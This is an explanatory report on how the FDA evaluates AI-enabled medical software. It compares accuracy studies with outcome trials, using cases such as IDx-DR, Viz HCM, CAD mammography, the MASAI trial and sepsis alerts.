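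The FDA's *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013) describes the studies that companies use as their main evidence. It separates diagnostic devices from devices that treat people or change their appearance. Diagnostic devices include "algorithms that combine subject data" into a classification, score or index for one person, so risk scores count as diagnostic, like scans and blood tests.

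In a diagnostic performance study, researchers run the device on patients but do not use the results in their care. They compare each result with a clinical reference standard, which is the best available way to establish whether the patient has the condition. For breast cancer, that might be a biopsy. The reference standard must not use the device's output, because that output would then be partly compared with itself. If there is no reference standard, researchers can compare the device with another test, but this shows only whether the two agree, and both could be wrong.

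In a clinical outcome study, researchers assign patients to an intervention and follow what happens to them. For a diagnostic device, the intervention is managing patients using the device's result. For example, researchers might show a risk score to only one group's doctors.

Most diagnostic devices need only a performance study, but the FDA says an outcome study can be appropriate when diagnosis and treatment happen together, as in some endoscopy procedures, or when the benefit of an accurate diagnosis "is not clear". The second situation could apply to much predictive software. For example, a program might correctly identify patients who will return to the hospital within a month even though nobody knows how to prevent it.

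The guidance also describes a diagnostic device's safety and effectiveness as hard to separate. Software that only displays a result can harm patients indirectly, because a wrong result can lead to the wrong treatment. Its error rate is therefore evidence about both safety and effectiveness.

### The three IMDRF questions

In 2017 the IMDRF published a method for evaluating software. Chen (2026), in *SaMD Clinical Evaluation*, a consultant's guide, names its three elements. Each answers a question, which can be illustrated with a program that estimates the risk of a hip fracture from a patient's bone density:

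- Valid clinical association asks whether the output has an accepted connection to the condition. The maker could cite published research linking low bone density to fractures.
- Analytical validation asks whether the software processes its input correctly. The maker would check that the program calculates the right score every time, including when some data are missing.
- Clinical validation asks whether the output serves its purpose in the patients it is for. The maker would check whether people with high scores break their hips more often.

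A program can pass the first two and fail the third. It might correctly apply a sound formula to patients much younger than those in the original research, for whom the scores mean little. But for a program that claims to predict fractures, even clinical validation requires the maker to show only that the predictions are good, not that anyone avoided a fracture.

The FDA adopted this method as guidance in December 2017 and withdrew it in January 2026. FDA's *Withdrawn or Expired Guidance* lists titles and dates but not reasons. A blog post, *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered — Then Deleted the Answer* (techinhsr, 2026), complained that the withdrawal came with no press release, comment period or replacement.

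Others have had to guess at the FDA's motive. Sheppard Mullin treated the withdrawal as part of the administration's push for deregulation. McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, thought it fitted that trend too, but offered another possible explanation, that the FDA was undoing "an ill-advised case of regulatory copy and paste". This explanation is plausible because the IMDRF wrote its method for many legal systems, and the method's terms do not match those of the US statute.

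The withdrawal did not change the statute or 21 CFR 860.7, so the FDA can still ask a company for everything the three questions cover. Companies have lost a convenient outline for planning their evidence, though some will presumably keep using it, since the IMDRF's own document still exists.

### How to measure accuracy

Four figures describe how well software detects a condition:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags.
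- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right.
- Negative predictive value is the share of people without an alert who really do not have the condition.

Suppose a hospital group runs a program on 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have a dangerous condition. The program has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

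| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 14%. Most alerts are false because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among healthy patients produces many false alerts. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients had the condition, two out of three alerts from the same program would be correct. A predictive value is therefore of little use unless the maker also reports how common the condition was.

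Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. This program is right for 89.8% of patients, while a program that never raised an alert would be right for 98% but would detect no cases.

### From accurate alerts to fewer deaths

The 160 correct alerts benefit fewer than 160 patients. Suppose clinicians would have found 120 of these patients without the software, so it adds 40. If earlier treatment lowers the risk of death among those 40 by 5 percentage points, the software prevents two deaths.

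Preventing two deaths among 10,000 patients is worthwhile if the 980 false alerts do little harm. But if the follow-up tests killed one in every 490 people who had them unnecessarily, they would cancel out the benefit, even though the program's sensitivity and specificity would be the same.

Measuring accuracy takes far fewer patients than measuring the effect on deaths. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the maker needs about 246 patients with the condition (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05²). It might find them in hospital records within weeks.

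Suppose a trial measures the software's effect on deaths, and 20% of the 200 patients with the condition would die without the software. That is 40 deaths per 10,000 patients, which the software would reduce to 38. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between death rates of 0.40% and 0.38% at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need roughly 1.5 million patients in each arm.

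The researchers could reduce that number by running the software on everyone and randomizing only the patients with an alert, so that the alert is either shown to their clinicians or hidden. They would then need about 135,000 patients per arm, but the software would still have to screen about 2.4 million people to find them. They would also need a good ethical reason for hiding alerts from half the clinicians.

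A more practical trial could count diagnoses instead of deaths. If clinicians on their own found three-quarters of all cases, and the same share of those the software misses, the software would raise the number of diagnoses from 150 to 190 per 10,000 patients. About 16,000 patients per arm would be enough to detect that increase. This would be much better evidence than accuracy alone because it would show whether the alerts changed what clinicians found, though not whether the additional diagnoses prevented any deaths.

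### Four products and their evidence

The first two products in this table came to market on accuracy evidence. Researchers tested the other two for their effects on patients.

| Product | Purpose | Study | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (De Novo, 2018) | Detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes | 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, with 819 in the main analysis | Flagged 173 of 198 people with more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 others (89.5%) |
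| Sepsis ImmunoScore (De Novo, 2024) | Estimates the risk of sepsis within 24 hours | Validation in 698 patients at hospitals that had not supplied data for building the model | Ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 81% of the time |
| reSET (De Novo, 2017) | Provides therapy for substance use disorder | Randomized trial in 399 patients over 12 weeks | 40.3% abstinent, compared with 17.6% in standard treatment |
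| UpDoc (510(k), 2025) | Adjusts insulin doses under a clinician's rules | Randomized trial in 32 patients over 8 weeks, published in 2023 | 81% reached their blood sugar goal, compared with 25% in usual care |

IDx-DR analyzes photographs of the retina and gives a primary care clinic one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or test again in a year. For the reference standard, a specialized reading center graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The program exceeded the company's preset targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

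The IDx-DR study did not measure whether patients kept their sight. But trials decades earlier had shown that laser treatment greatly reduces severe vision loss in advanced retinopathy, so there was good reason to expect that finding the disease would help. Relying on accuracy is most justified when, as here, other studies have already tested the treatment that follows a correct result.

The case is weaker for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines 22 measurements, including vital signs and blood tests, to place patients in one of four risk groups. It is for patients whom doctors already suspect of having an infection, and many of them may be getting antibiotics before the score appears. For those patients, a correct score would change little. This looks like the FDA's example of a diagnostic whose benefit "is not clear", but the agency authorized the product based on how well it predicted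 sepsis.

In the sepsis study, none of the patients in the lowest risk group died in the hospital, compared with 18.2% of those in the highest. Although death is a patient outcome, this result is evidence of accuracy because it shows that the score identifies patients who are very ill. Showing that the score saved lives would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors did not have it.

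### What trials of treatment software add

reSET delivers lessons based on cognitive behavioral therapy to people with problems involving alcohol, cocaine, marijuana or stimulants. No reference standard could tell its maker whether a lesson was "correct". The company claimed that patients would do better, so it needed a comparison with patients who did not have the program.

People who enter a trial often improve without any help from the product, so most treatment studies need a comparison group rather than only comparing patients with their own condition at the start. The FDA warns that patients who join at their worst tend to return toward their average, and that the extra attention they get in a trial can also help.

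reSET's trial had a comparison group, but the patients knew which treatment they were getting. Those using the program also earned small prizes for completing lessons and for drug-free urine tests. The result therefore applies to lessons and prizes together, and the FDA authorized reSET for use with such rewards. Abstinence over the last four weeks of a 12-week trial is also some distance from lasting recovery.

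Despite these limitations, the trial measured the outcome the product is meant to improve. A few hundred people were enough because they all had the condition and the effect was large. A trial needs only about 60 patients per arm to detect a difference between 17.6% and 40.3%, compared with 1.5 million for the hypothetical alert. The FDA can ask for outcome evidence on treatments partly because companies can afford to collect it.

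The trial behind UpDoc was much smaller. Researchers at Stanford tested a voice assistant that asked patients about their blood sugar and told them how to adjust their long-acting insulin, following rules from their clinician. Patients with the assistant reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days, while most patients in usual care had not reached one after eight weeks. Fasting blood sugar fell by about 46 mg/dL with the assistant and rose by 23 mg/dL with usual care.

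The differences are large, but with 16 patients per arm, three or four unusual patients could change the figures considerably. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether patients had fewer heart attacks or less kidney damage. Doctors accept blood sugar as a stand-in for such complications, so outcome evidence for an insulin program usually means better blood sugar readings.

The FDA also did not need this trial the way it needed reSET's. UpDoc's 510(k) was for a dose calculator, and a company can often show that a calculator is equivalent to an older one by testing whether it applies the clinician's rules correctly. Software that affects treatment can therefore reach the market without a trial of its effects, particularly when the company claims that it calculates a dose, not that it improves health.

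The FDA is likely to have more questions about a program that makes more of the decisions itself. Atman Health is developing a system that adjusts heart failure drugs, which can cause kidney injury or an irregular heartbeat if the dose is wrong. Like UpDoc, it uses a language model for conversation and fixed rules for clinical decisions. Hodson (2026) reports in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* that the company first plans a study in "shadow mode", in which the software runs without affecting care. It then plans to apply for an investigational device exemption, the FDA's permission to test a risky device on patients, before it seeks De Novo classification.

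### Special controls for heart software

Viz HCM analyzes an ordinary ECG for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), a thickening of the heart muscle that often goes undiagnosed. If it finds them, it notifies a clinician, who can order an ultrasound or another test. The FDA granted the maker's De Novo request in August 2023, which created the Class II category "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software." A final order formally establishing the category took effect on September 11, 2026, according to *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026).

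FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets out the special controls that every product in the category has to meet:

- The maker must test the software on representative real-world data from at least three geographically diverse sites that did not supply training data.
- It must report measures such as sensitivity and specificity, with separate results for each site, type of recording equipment and relevant group of patients.
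- It must justify its performance targets in light of the risks of follow-up testing.
- It must study whether the intended users might misinterpret the output.
- The label must warn users not to rule out follow-up just because the software found nothing.

None of these controls requires evidence that patients live longer or feel better. The FDA reasoned that detecting an uncommon, hard-to-diagnose disease "represents a benefit" in itself.

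The main study of Viz HCM used 3,196 past ECGs from three Massachusetts hospitals, including 291 from patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM). The software flagged 199 of the 291, a sensitivity of 68.4% (95% confidence interval 62.8% to 73.5%), and its specificity was 99.1%. In the study, 89% of the flags were correct, but HCM was about 45 times as common there as in the population the FDA had in mind, which has two cases per 1,000 people. The FDA calculated that only 13.7% of flags would be correct in that population. It accepted this because the follow-up tests carry little risk.

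Because of the reporting rules, clinics can see that sensitivity was 75.0% in men and 61.2% in women, and that it ranged from 57.5% to 73.9% among the hospitals. A clinic that saw only the overall figure would not know that the software had missed almost two in five of the women with HCM.

A more basic weakness of the study is that its patients with HCM already had a diagnosis, while Viz HCM is supposed to find people whom doctors have missed. The FDA accepted patients as negative if their charts did not mention the disease and any available imaging did not show it. Someone with undiagnosed HCM could therefore count as negative, and a correct flag for that person would have counted as a false alarm. The study is fairly good evidence that the software recognizes known cases, but weaker evidence that it recognizes HCM in undiagnosed patients, for whom it would be most useful and whose disease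 may be milder.

The FDA's reasoning about missed cases is also unconvincing. It called false negatives the primary risk, then wrote that the specificity was high enough to address them, but specificity describes people without the disease. Sensitivity measures how many cases the software catches, and it missed 92 of the 291 patients who had HCM. The label's warning is better protection, as is the fact that clinicians are expected to use the software alongside their normal care.

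The three hospitals also don't seem very geographically diverse, since two were in the Boston area and the third was in nearby Salem. Special controls can look strict but still leave the FDA a lot of discretion over what satisfies them.

Other companies now use the same category. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* lists seven types of software under it, for conditions that include coronary artery disease and pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). In August 2026 the FDA cleared Tempus ECG-PH, which looks for signs of pulmonary hypertension in patients aged 40 or older with symptoms such as breathlessness. Its maker says it is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*). The FDA therefore counts detection as a benefit well beyond HCM, although the value of early detection varies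 by disease.

### Is information a benefit in itself?

People who defend authorizing software on accuracy usually argue that a correct diagnosis is valuable even before anyone acts on it, and that the software is not responsible for the result because a clinician decides what to do next.

The first point is often true. A diagnosis can explain years of symptoms or help someone plan for the future. Because HCM often runs in families, a diagnosis can also prompt relatives to get tested. Doctors also use a single test for many purposes, and it would be unreasonable to require a separate trial for every decision that a potassium reading might influence.

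But at the FDA's assumed rate of disease, six out of seven Viz HCM notifications would be wrong, so a notification is mainly a reason to do another test. Its value depends on whether the clinician orders that test, the patient gets it, and the result leads to better care. Even a correct diagnosis can do harm if the disease would never have caused trouble and the treatment has side effects.

A clinician's control over the decision can't explain why the two kinds of software face different standards of evidence. Doctors also decide whether to prescribe a drug, and reSET was available only by prescription, but drug makers and reSET's maker still had to show that their treatments worked. The makers' claims explain the difference better, because reSET's maker claimed an effect on patients, while Viz HCM's maker claimed only that the software would flag possible cases of a disease.

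Clinicians also have less control than this argument requires. They can check an alert, but nobody reviews the patients the software did not flag, as with the IMDRF's prediabetes program. This difference is greatest with IDx-DR, which clinics use because they have no eye specialist. A specialist will examine the patients it refers, but a patient with a false negative may hear nothing more for a year.

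A better justification links two kinds of evidence. If a study shows that software finds a disease accurately, and trials show that treating the disease helps, regulators can reasonably infer that the software will help. The inference holds only if the software finds patients like those in the treatment trials, finds them sooner than doctors would have, and leads to treatment they would not otherwise have received. IDx-DR meets these conditions fairly well, at least where patients were not getting eye exams. It is uncertain how much sooner patients get treatment with the Sepsis ImmunoScore. The Viz HCM study did not include the undiagnosed patients on whom the benefit depends.

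The FDA could apply this test without demanding very large trials. It could ask the makers of detection software to identify the treatment evidence they rely on and explain why it applies to the patients their software finds. If that link was weak, the FDA could require a trial that counted diagnoses or measured the time to treatment, either before authorization or soon afterwards. Its 2013 guidance already allows for such studies.

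The current approach gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible. A company that advertised fewer deaths from sepsis would need evidence of fewer deaths, while one that sells a sepsis risk score needs to show only that the score predicts sepsis. A hospital may still buy the risk score to reduce deaths. The company's claim is true and the FDA has checked it, but nobody has tested whether using the score saves lives.

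## Whether accurate software improves care

A correct output helps a patient only if it gives the clinician new information, arrives while there is still time to act, and changes what the clinician does, and if the resulting treatment works. If each of these four steps succeeds for 70% of the patients who reach it, only about 24% of the patients whom the software correctly identifies will benefit.

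Accuracy studies do not test these steps. Mammography and sepsis are good test cases because researchers have studied software for both in everyday care.

### The first generation of mammography software

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammograms in 1998. CAD marks suspicious spots on the image, and the radiologist decides whether the woman needs more tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that early studies supporting CAD took place in laboratories and measured how often the programs marked cancers on selected mammograms. In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. CAD was costing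 more than $400 million a year.

CAD performed poorly in practice. Researchers followed 43 US facilities from 1998 to 2002 and compared seven of them before and after they adopted CAD. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 cases per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity seemed to improve, from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

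That study covered radiologists who were new to CAD, and many of them were still reading film. Lehman and colleagues addressed both problems by studying 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists had read 495,818 of them with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change these results.

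The software could find cancers, so the problem arose when radiologists interpreted its marks. Lehman and colleagues considered the most optimistic estimate, in which CAD helps radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Radiologists would then have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each useful one. A radiologist who has learned that nearly every mark is wrong may well dismiss the right one too.

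CAD may also have made some radiologists less careful about areas it did not mark, a form of automation bias. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this is a subgroup result. Neither study was randomized, so differences between facilities could explain part of the findings. Still, both were large studies of ordinary practice, and neither found the benefit that CAD's supporters needed to show.

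### A randomized trial of modern mammography AI

Modern AI has done better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

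The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled round. These cancers tend to be aggressive, so a good screening program should have few of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 expert position paper.

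| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. This helps where breast radiologists are scarce, even if finding the additional cancers did not help patients.

The evidence that women were better off is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. But the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial's designers set out to show that AI was not worse by more than 20%, and it narrowly met that target. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against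 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as a description.

AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. So at most about one in seven of the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next screening round. Some of the rest would have been found at the next round, and finding them two years sooner may make treatment easier. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, in which case treatment was unnecessary. The trial cannot yet show how many cancers belong to each group.

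The rise in sensitivity does not settle whether the extra detections help patients, because MASAI's sensitivity is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found. The extra detections alone would have raised it from about 74% to 78%, even if interval cancers had not fallen and every extra cancer had been harmless. The European panel takes it as a sign of benefit that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but a harmless cancer would also be small and would not have spread. Results from the next screening round would help, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find then.

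American radiologists used the older CAD software as an extra check on every image, while the Swedish program used the newer AI mainly to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so there is often no second reading to eliminate. American radiologists also call back many more healthy women; specificity was about 91% in Lehman's study and 98.5% in MASAI. A US clinic that bought the Swedish program's software could therefore get quite different results.

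### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis should be a favorable case for an alert because treatment is urgent, and earlier recognition can lead to earlier antibiotics and better survival. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, also notes that hospitals already record how quickly they treat sepsis.

Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems, built an early, widely used sepsis model into its software. A 2021 evaluation found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients, according to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They present this as a warning about weak validation. The warning is a good one, but the model had not gone through FDA review, so the evaluation does not show that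 an authorized device failed.

False alarms can also cause clinicians to miss correct alerts. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chairs the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that many warning programs raise so many false alarms that clinicians turn the alert off "without even acknowledging it".

Clinicians evaluated almost 90% of the alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system that researchers evaluated in 2022, and more than half of them within an hour, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. That is much higher than the 6% to 45% response rate that the researchers gave as usual for such systems.

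The best-known result from TREWS is an 18.7% relative reduction in deaths among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, compared with patients whose alert waited longer. The software flagged patients in both groups, so the study did not compare patients who had the software with patients who did not. The systematic review rates this result at serious risk of bias, because clinicians may respond faster to patients who are obviously infected, or on shifts with more staff. Either could affect survival whatever the software did. The study shows that clinicians will use a well-designed alert, but gives weaker evidence that the alert saves lives.

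A before-and-after study at the University of California, San Diego, of a deep-learning model that alerted emergency nurses avoids that problem. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, a literature review, reports that in-hospital deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. The relative reduction was 17%, which implies a fall from about 11% to about 9%. The researchers adjusted for the season, the mix of patients and long-term trends, but they could not rule out the effect of other improvements in care that began at about the same time.

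ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a similar result from hospitals in northwest London, England. Patients flagged by a digital alert were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour, and deaths in the hospital fell by 14% in relative terms. This evaluation was not randomized either, but it measured treatment as well as deaths, and the earlier antibiotics make it more plausible that the alert helped reduce deaths.

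Randomized evidence is scarcer. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, June 2026) reports a trial of a tool that uses a language model to read patients' records in near real time and check whether their care met SEP-1, Medicare's quality measure for treating severe sepsis and septic shock. The tool does not detect sepsis. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% among physicians with the tool and 70.1% among those without it. Human reviewers agreed with the tool's feedback in 92% of cases. The tool had no significant effect on intensive care admissions or deaths within 30 days.

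The output was accurate and changed what physicians did, but the trial did not show that patients fared better. With only 301 patients, it was too small to rule out an effect on deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 11% to 9%, researchers would need about 4,000 patients in each group, and more if they randomized physicians instead of patients. But better compliance with a checklist does not prove that patients benefit, because some steps may matter much more than others.

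An alert can be useful without AI. A randomized trial called SCREEN tested sepsis alerts based on qSOFA, a simple three-item bedside score, in five hospitals. The researchers switched the alerts on for groups of wards in a random order, and the wards still waiting served as the comparison. The in-hospital death rate was slightly lower with the alerts. Critical Care Reviews comments that even a small effect can matter across many patients, but that hospitals have to weigh it against false alarms and complications from antibiotics. The trial raises the standard for companies selling sophisticated sepsis models, because hospitals need to know whether a model works better than a simple rule, not just better than no alert.

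### When the output reaches someone who acts

The clearest successes come from alerts that quickly lead to a specific response. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a multi-hospital randomized trial, an AI read patients' ECGs and alerted physicians to those at high risk of dying, and deaths fell. Among high-risk patients, those whose physicians got the alert received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the control group.

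That comparison was a secondary outcome based on few deaths, and the true effect is probably smaller. The confidence interval runs from a 44% reduction to a 99% reduction. The researchers also do not know exactly how the alert saved lives. Even so, the trial tested whether the software's output led to better patient survival, and it found a benefit.

A hospital can also make accurate software more likely to improve care by removing a step between the software's output and the response. The Epic Deterioration Index scores how likely a hospital patient is to get worse, and a nurse or doctor who sees a high score normally decides whether to call for help. Nahass and colleagues studied a system that notified the rapid response team automatically. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports that the team was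 called more often and fewer patients died. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

These results suggest that software may help more when it prompts immediate action, but the decision support exclusion favors software that leaves clinicians free to consider its advice. The software with the best chance of improving survival will therefore often be a device that needs authorization. This does not make the exclusion wrong, because an automatic call based on a bad score occupies a team that another patient may need.

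### What companies have disclosed about authorized devices

Several research groups have counted how many authorized AI devices come with evidence from real patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public FDA documents for 903 devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 691. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials of all 1,357 devices on the FDA's list in December 2025.

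| Review | Devices authorized by | Studies found | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2023 | 6 of 691 devices cited a randomized trial | 3 devices |
| Windecker and colleagues | August 2024 | 505 of 903 reported a clinical performance study, 12 of them randomized | Not counted |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | December 2025 | 34 of 1,357 had a linked registered trial | 3 devices |

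The three reviews cover many of the same devices, so their findings are not independent. They also define outcomes differently. Lin and colleagues counted any patient outcome in an FDA summary, including vital signs. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only trials whose main outcome was a measure such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of their 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure of health.

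The figure of three in 1,357 is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly by looking for registration numbers on the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, and they acknowledge that this could miss some. It would miss most trials that began after clearance. Their table lists no trials run in a single country outside the United States, so they apparently did not count MASAI, although it tested an FDA-cleared product and their article cites an early report from it.

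It is also unclear how many of the devices need an outcome trial. More than three-quarters are for radiology, and a program that sharpens an image or measures an organ may be too far removed from any treatment decision for such a trial to make sense. A better measure would be how many makers of devices that flag disease or predict risk can cite evidence about patient outcomes, but none of these reviews provides that count.

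A hospital often can't learn from a device's public documents how accurate it is, let alone whether it improves care. Windecker and colleagues found an explicit statement in 218 submissions that no clinical performance study had been done, and no information either way in another 180. Among the 505 devices with a study, the public documents included the sensitivity of only 183.

### What recalls reveal

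*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

Recalls are less common for standalone software than for products that combine software with hardware. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 14 of 664 standalone programs (2.1%) and 29 of 239 combined products (12.1%).

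This difference makes it harder to tell whether devices without clinical studies are more likely to fail. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. They adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware. In Ren's data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for hardware and other features, the link was much less certain. Devices whose documents did not mention a study had an estimated 39% higher rate of recall, but the plausible range was from 16% lower to more than three times as high.

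Recalls are a poor measure of whether a device benefits patients. Lin and colleagues list reasons for recalls such as lost scans, incorrect doses and a machine noisy enough to damage hearing. There is no reason to recall a program that works as designed but never changes a patient's treatment. Radiologists used CAD for years without much benefit to patients, and the evidence against it came from comparing cancer records, not from reports of malfunctions.

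### The case for requiring proof of benefit

In a 2019 article in *Science*, Ravi Parikh, Ziad Obermeyer and Amol Navathe argued that predictive algorithms should have to show clinical benefit, not just good predictions. They reasoned that a prediction affects care only when someone acts on it, so a test that ignores the action can't show whether the product does what it was bought to do. Parikh was later the senior author of Lin's review.

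CAD is the best evidence for this position. It passed a test of detection, Medicare paid extra for it, and most American screening programs adopted it before anyone had good evidence on whether it helped women. A large randomized trial at the start could have saved much of that money and spared some women unnecessary biopsies.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose evaluating devices in three stages. Companies would first validate a device on past data from diverse patients. Around the time of clearance, they would study it in at least 500 patients during real care. After clearance, they would run trials at several centers, with at least 2,000 patients, to measure outcomes such as deaths and readmissions.

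The order is sensible, but basing the number of patients on the size of the expected effect would work better than fixing one number for every device. A trial of 2,000 patients would be about a quarter of the size needed to detect the fall in sepsis deaths reported from San Diego. MASAI had more than 100,000 participants and still could not establish whether AI reduced interval cancers. For a treatment program with a large effect, 2,000 patients may be far more than necessary.

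### Slow trials and changing software

Companies can reply that outcome trials take too long. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a 2026 review, adds that clinical validation of AI devices is expensive and requires a lot of expertise. If a product does help, patients go without its benefits while they wait for it.

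How long an outcome trial takes depends on the disease. Researchers need years to count interval cancers but only weeks to count sepsis deaths. Delay is therefore a good reason not to require an outcome trial before every cancer-detection program goes on sale, but it is a poor reason to exempt a sepsis alert.

Software also changes while a trial is running. MASAI tested version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, which has since reached at least version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

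This comparison suggests that a company could run one outcome trial, then retest each new version on the same stored images. If the new version did at least as well, the trial's result would probably still apply. Retesting would not be enough if the company changed how clinicians use the product, for example by letting the AI clear some mammograms without a radiologist's review.

The interval cancer figures also show how much of the potential benefit can be lost after software flags a cancer. The old version gave its top score to 45% of the mammograms that came before an interval cancer, but in MASAI, which used the same version, the interval cancer rate fell by only about an eighth, and even that may have been chance. The two studies covered different women, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But a top score in MASAI only led to a second reading, and the radiologists still had to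 see something suspicious enough to call the woman back.

A harder objection is that benefit depends on the hospital as well as the software. An alert that could save lives where a nurse is free to respond may do nothing on an understaffed ward. The maker can reasonably argue that its product should not lose authorization because a customer is short of staff. But this dependence on staffing also weakens the case for relying on accuracy, since a product's sensitivity is an even poorer guide to whether it will help on that ward. A trial across several types of hospital would at least show how much the benefit varied and which conditions a buyer needs to have in place.

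### Gathering the evidence after release

Many of these problems would be smaller if companies could sell a device first and prove its benefit later. Real use involves more patients than any trial, including groups that trials leave out. Windecker and colleagues recommend continued monitoring because a model's performance can change as patients and equipment change.

CAD shows what can go wrong when evidence is gathered after release. Registries eventually revealed its weaknesses, but their main results came nine and 17 years after approval. By the time of the second study, CAD was routine and facilities had no financial reason to stop using it. Any plan to gather evidence later therefore needs a deadline and a stated consequence if the evidence is late or unfavorable.

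Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company provides confirmatory data. This would give companies early revenue and a reason to finish the confirmatory study. But 510(k) clearances do not currently expire, and the FDA might need new authority from Congress to change that. Regulators can also find it hard to withdraw a product that hospitals have built into their routines, so the deadline should come early.

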